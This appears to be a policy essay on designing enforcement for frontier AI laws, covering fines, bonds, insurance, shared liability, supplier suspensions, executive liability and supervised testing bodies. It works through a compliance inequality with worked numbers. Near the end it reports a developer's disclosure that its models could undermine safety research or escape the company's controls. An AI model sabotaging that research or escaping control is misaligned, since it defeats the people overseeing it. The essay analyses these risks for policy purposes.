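People who understand frontier AI well enough to write the rules often move between companies and government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves make it harder for a state to find experts whom every developer will accept as independent, although they do not show that any of the three favoured a future employer.

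### Developers outside the law's reach

Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead over its Chinese rivals and trains two frontier models a year. If the waiting period delays its research by 27 days per model, it would lose 54 days a year to a rival that did not wait. Its lead would then last a little over three years if nothing else changed. Amodei believes the United States can tolerate some delay and wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve its lead.

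A rule about selling models can apply equally to foreign companies. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for the United States. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models to an industry-funded body for testing, and passing could later become a condition of selling in the country. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The US government could forbid American companies to sell an untested model, but it would struggle to stop people downloading one whose weights were already public.

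American rivals can also be a problem until a law binds them all. While Anthropic delayed its next training run, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should avoid putting careful developers and countries at a disadvantage. They suggest that once automated research becomes dangerous enough, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. A company could keep earning money from its current products while doing so.

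## Enforcement designs for a developer that cannot afford to comply

The fines in today's AI laws are far too small to deter the desperate developer, which would comply only if it expected to lose 75 percent of its value for a breach. Lawyers and researchers have proposed other designs, and the compliance inequality,

p × min(F, V) ≥ V(1 − c/b),

shows how each might help. Some designs get around the limit that the company's value V places on the fine F. Others raise c, the chance of surviving a delay, lower b, the chance of surviving after a breach, or raise p, the chance of punishment.

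### Money at risk before a breach

A regulator can avoid the limit on fines by collecting money in advance. Bonds reduced pollution from small oil companies in Texas, but a bond large enough to deter the desperate developer might use up the cash it needs to survive a delay. The regulator could instead build up the bond by taking a small share of each funding round while investors are still willing to invest. But a developer that raised little would have only a small bond to lose.

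Compulsory insurance ties up less cash. Like the surety behind a bond, the insurer has a reason to check the developer's safeguards, and a developer that no insurer would accept could not operate. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

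The market for AI insurance already looks thin. OpenAI had reportedly secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion, and OpenAI's cover would pay for 0.24 percent of a disaster that costly. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A law could limit the insurance it requires to what the market can supply, but someone else would have to cover any losses above that amount.

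#### A government indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure those risks. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. By contrast, the US government once charged nuclear plants a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output for similar cover, so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more carefully.

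Trout would price the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predict on average that 10 percent of them will call a training run dangerous, but 20 percent do, those 20 percent earn a bonus. People who hold an unusual view tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than other people do, so they can usually expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided they think most other respondents are honest too.

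Developers would want to report low risks and might agree with each other to do so. Trout would exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

The fee also would not deter the desperate developer from releasing a model that failed a safety test, because the developer would have paid it before training and would not get it back either way. The government could fix this by returning part of the fee to developers that kept the condition, which would make that part work like a bond.

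#### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also punish a developer for risking a catastrophe that did not happen. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates patients into joining when too few volunteer. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would have the developer compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the much larger disaster that such a deceptive system might have caused.

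Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can make the developer take account of a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. If only ten occur, the limit is $100 billion. Weil accepts this limitation and suggests that if near misses prove rare, the government may need to approve models in advance, as the FDA approves drugs.

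Trout objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary so much that developers might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good safeguards. The fee he proposes would give developers a clearer price, but the survey behind it is hardly better tested.

A large claim for damages could even make a healthy developer desperate. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company facing a ruinous lawsuit might rush into something risky before the court ruled, because only a very large profit would let it pay the damages and stay in business.

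Weil favours strict liability, but Ramakrishnan, like Shavell, finds that a negligence rule works better when a company could not pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among safety programmes of different quality. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the expected loss from a disaster.

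| Cost of programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to developer under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million programme because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, if courts considered the $50 million programme reasonable, the developer would choose it to avoid liability, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts required the $200 million programme, the developer would be better off spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore helps only if the required precautions are not too expensive, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also require precautions before any harm occurs.

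### Making others pay or act

#### Rival developers

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He modelled the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, as judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If a catastrophe cost $500 billion and the company responsible could pay only $100 billion, a rival with 40 percent of the remaining developers' total risk would owe $160 billion of the $400 billion shortfall.

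The desperate developer would still lose no more than its own value, but its rivals would have a strong reason to watch it. If its unsafe release raised the chance of that catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the rivals' expected payment would rise by $4 billion. They might report the breach, share safety tools, or even lend the developer enough money to wait. Reporting the breach would raise p, and lending the money would raise c.

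A developer might take more risks if others must pay for the damage. Friedman replies that its rivals would normally pay only after it had spent everything it had, and that the public already bears any damage the developer can't pay for. He would also exempt safety agreements between developers from antitrust law. That would remove one obstacle to cooperation, but courts would need to stop companies from using safety as an excuse to fix prices or shut out a competitor.

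Frontier developers already share some of each other's risk. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Friedman's plan would turn this vague risk into a specific financial liability. But a $160 billion liability would exceed the $132 billion Anthropic held in September, so one company's disaster could leave others desperate as well.

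#### Suppliers

A law could require cloud companies to suspend a developer's training capacity when the regulator finds a breach. This would lower b and, unlike a ban on sales, would also affect models the developer uses only internally. A duty on chip makers would work more slowly because they can withhold future deliveries but can't take back chips they have already sold.

Suppliers would lose a lot of revenue by suspending service to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under contracts that run into 2029, and at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, a six-month suspension could cost SpaceXAI $18.6 billion. Some suppliers might instead be too eager to suspend service because, as NDTV Profit reports, the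 major cloud companies also sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

Both problems would be smaller if the regulator made the decision and the supplier only carried it out. The developer could also be required to keep paying during the suspension, which would protect the supplier and make the breach less profitable.

#### Company officers

Executives can lose their own money even if the company has none left. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophic harms if their company had not hired competent, independent evaluators.

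Suppose a chief executive owns 1 percent of the desperate developer. Her shares are worth 0.2 on average if it complies and 0.8 if it does not, so she gains 0.6 if it breaks the requirements. A personal penalty of 1.2 would cancel that gain if courts imposed it half the time. A founder with 20 percent would gain 12, so his penalty would have to be 24, which he could hardly pay if most of his wealth was in the company. Personal liability therefore works better on hired managers than on founders.

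A penalty on the chief executive also works better if it applies to the breach itself, whether or not a catastrophe follows. If the breach had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and she were penalized only after one occurred, the penalty would have to be at least 60, instead of 1.2, to deter her.

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, because what they find could be used against them in court. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any such change would be enough.

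### Making compliance survivable

#### The same delay for everyone

Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to every frontier developer under American law, so it would raise c for all of them. But a developer that failed a test and needed six months to fix its model would still fall behind rivals that waited only 60 to 90 days.

Stopping every developer until the slowest was ready would protect the slowest better than a fixed wait, but it would punish careful companies for a rival's mistakes. It would also give a developer that was behind a reason to fail its test on purpose. A fixed wait is fairer, although it solves only part of the problem.

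#### Loans and tax credits

The government could lend money to a developer that has to wait. The loan in an earlier example raised c to 0.5, which halved the required expected fine to 37.5. But financially healthy developers would want cheap loans too, and all developers would have less reason to save for a delay.

Charging for the loan in shares would discourage both. Suppose the government takes a fifth of the company. Complying is then worth 40 to the desperate developer's owners, four-fifths of 50 and twice what they would have without the loan. A healthy developer with a 90 percent chance of surviving the delay would refuse the loan, because its owners would have 80 with it, even if survival were certain, and 90 without it. But giving up the shares makes compliance less attractive to the desperate developer, so the expected fine has to be 50 instead of 37.5.

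In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety before anyone is in trouble. Developers would get tax credits for safety research, modelled on the credits that encouraged drug companies to study rare diseases after 1983. Customers who bought AI services with a safety certificate would also get a credit, perhaps 10 percent. Foreign developers might seek certificates to compete for American customers, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidized energy-efficient products.

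Arbel thinks the most serious objection to subsidizing safety research is that it is hard to tell apart from ordinary AI research. He would use audits, and argues that companies would gain little by misusing a modest subsidy because they already have strong reasons to improve their models. That seems plausible for a rich company, but a desperate one might take any money it could get. A company making losses also usually owes little tax, so a tax credit would not help it much unless the government paid the credit in cash.

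The customers' credit would affect the desperate developer more directly, since a model that failed its test would lose the certificate and become more expensive to buy. But a 10 percent credit would have cost the government about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 if all of Anthropic's sales that quarter had qualified.

#### Keeping services running

A regulator could require each developer to have a plan for serving its customers if the government suspends its newest model. The developer might keep an older, approved model ready, reserve enough computing capacity to run it, and test switching to it once a year. A second company could agree to take over if the developer closed.

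Like the orderly sale of a failed bank, such a plan would make the regulator more willing to act, because hospitals and other customers could switch to the older model within hours. The plan would also raise c, because the developer could keep earning money from the older model while it repaired the new one.

However, the older model might share the new one's fault, and copying a model to a back-up company gives thieves another place to steal it from. The regulator could reduce these risks by testing the older model separately and keeping the copy with a cloud company that already runs the model.

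When the US government blocked Fable in June, customers had little basis for planning because the government lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

### Making the regulator's threat believable

#### Automatic triggers and independent evaluators

An AI law could leave the regulator no choice at first, as the capital rules for American banks do. The law could suspend a model's release whenever the model failed a required test, and let the regulator lift the suspension only if a second agency agreed. Because the test might be wrong, the law should start with a short suspension and a quick retest instead of closing the company.

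A trigger also works only if someone reports the failure. Ramakrishnan argues that the law must give independent experts or officials the power to check developers' work before harm occurs. He notes that many of today's evaluators used to work for leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their goodwill for access to models. A legal right of access would end that dependence, and a ban on evaluators owning shares in developers would help with the financial conflict of interest.

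Better evaluators alone would not make the threat believable. Suppose the regulator discovers half of all breaches and punishes 40 percent of those it discovers, so the chance of punishment, p, is 0.2. If better evaluators raised the discovery rate to 90 percent, p would still be only 0.36. If an automatic trigger also raised the share punished to 90 percent, p would be 0.81. Even then, the fine would have to be at least 93 to deter the desperate developer, so raising the chance of punishment works best alongside measures that reduce how much punishment is needed.

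#### A supervised self-regulatory body

Hassabis modelled his proposed testing body on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review models, and the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also support the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

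Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a board with a seat for each member company and independent directors whom the supervising government agency must approve. Industry funding would let the body pay market wages, which governments struggle to match. He concedes that companies might come to control it, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public.

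FINRA tries to prevent this by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. But the public members' own conflicts of interest can gradually pull the board away from public priorities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article adds that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies.

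In a version described by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the body could investigate and recommend that a model lose its certificate, but a federal agency would decide whether to block it. Faced with a desperate developer, that agency would again have to choose between a loss of 25 and a loss of 40. The law could make the body's decision take effect unless the agency publicly overruled it within, say, ten days. Officials would then have to take responsibility for leniency that they could otherwise grant by doing nothing.

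A body of this kind could also offer rewards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorized private organizations certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company worth hundreds of billions would value this protection highly, but the desperate developer would not, because bankruptcy already protects it from most such claims.

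### A package for the desperate developer

These measures work better together. A fine alone deters the desperate developer only if the expected fine is at least 75. The developer is worth only 100, so if the regulator punishes half of all breaches, the expected fine cannot exceed 50.

Also requiring all rivals to wait lowers the expected fine needed for compliance to 25, so a fine of 50 imposed half the time is enough. The regulator might credibly threaten that fine, since the company could survive it, but it is still many times larger than existing laws allow.

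Finally, the regulator can block the release. If the block always works, a developer gains nothing by trying to break the condition. Its chance of survival is 0.6 whether or not it tries, so b equals c and no fine is needed. If the block works three times out of four, b is 0.65 and the expected fine must be about 8.

| Measures | c | b | Expected fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75 |
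| Fine, with rivals bound by the same rule | 0.6 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Same rule, plus a block that works three times in four | 0.6 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Same rule, plus a block that always works | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A perfect block would make the developer comply even without the rule for rivals, but the developer would then have an 80 percent chance of failing. In the earlier example, that risk added 24 to the public's expected losses, while compliance prevented a harm of only 10, so officials would be tempted not to use the block. If rivals have to wait too, compliance adds only 8. The block is then worth using, so the developer has more reason to believe that officials will use it.

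### Secret use, foreign rivals and harm too large to pay for

The package assumes that the developer profits from a breach only by releasing the model, but the developer might also use the model secretly to speed up its own research. If half the gain came from secret use, even a perfect block on release would leave b at 0.7, and the expected fine would have to be about 14. If the regulator detected secret use only one time in ten, the actual fine would have to be 143, which is more than the company is worth.

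An AI model can be dangerous even if only its developer uses it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work or escape the company's controls. Cloud companies could report how much computing power a developer uses, but they may be unable to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one. Evaluators working inside the developer would have a better chance.

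Foreign rivals weaken the package because they might not wait. If they took enough customers to reduce c from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected fine needed without a block would rise from 25 to 50. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments, since a foreign developer may own little in the country where it does harm. He also notes that governments can usually shield themselves from lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain a government that developed dangerous AI itself.

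Money cannot make up for some harms. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, Friedman reports, and AI might help someone spread a worse virus. Rival developers could not cover such losses, and Trout accepts that even governments could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. The risk-based fees he proposes could still discourage dangerous training runs, but only if experts recognized the danger in advance. A regulator would need the same foresight to block dangerous models.
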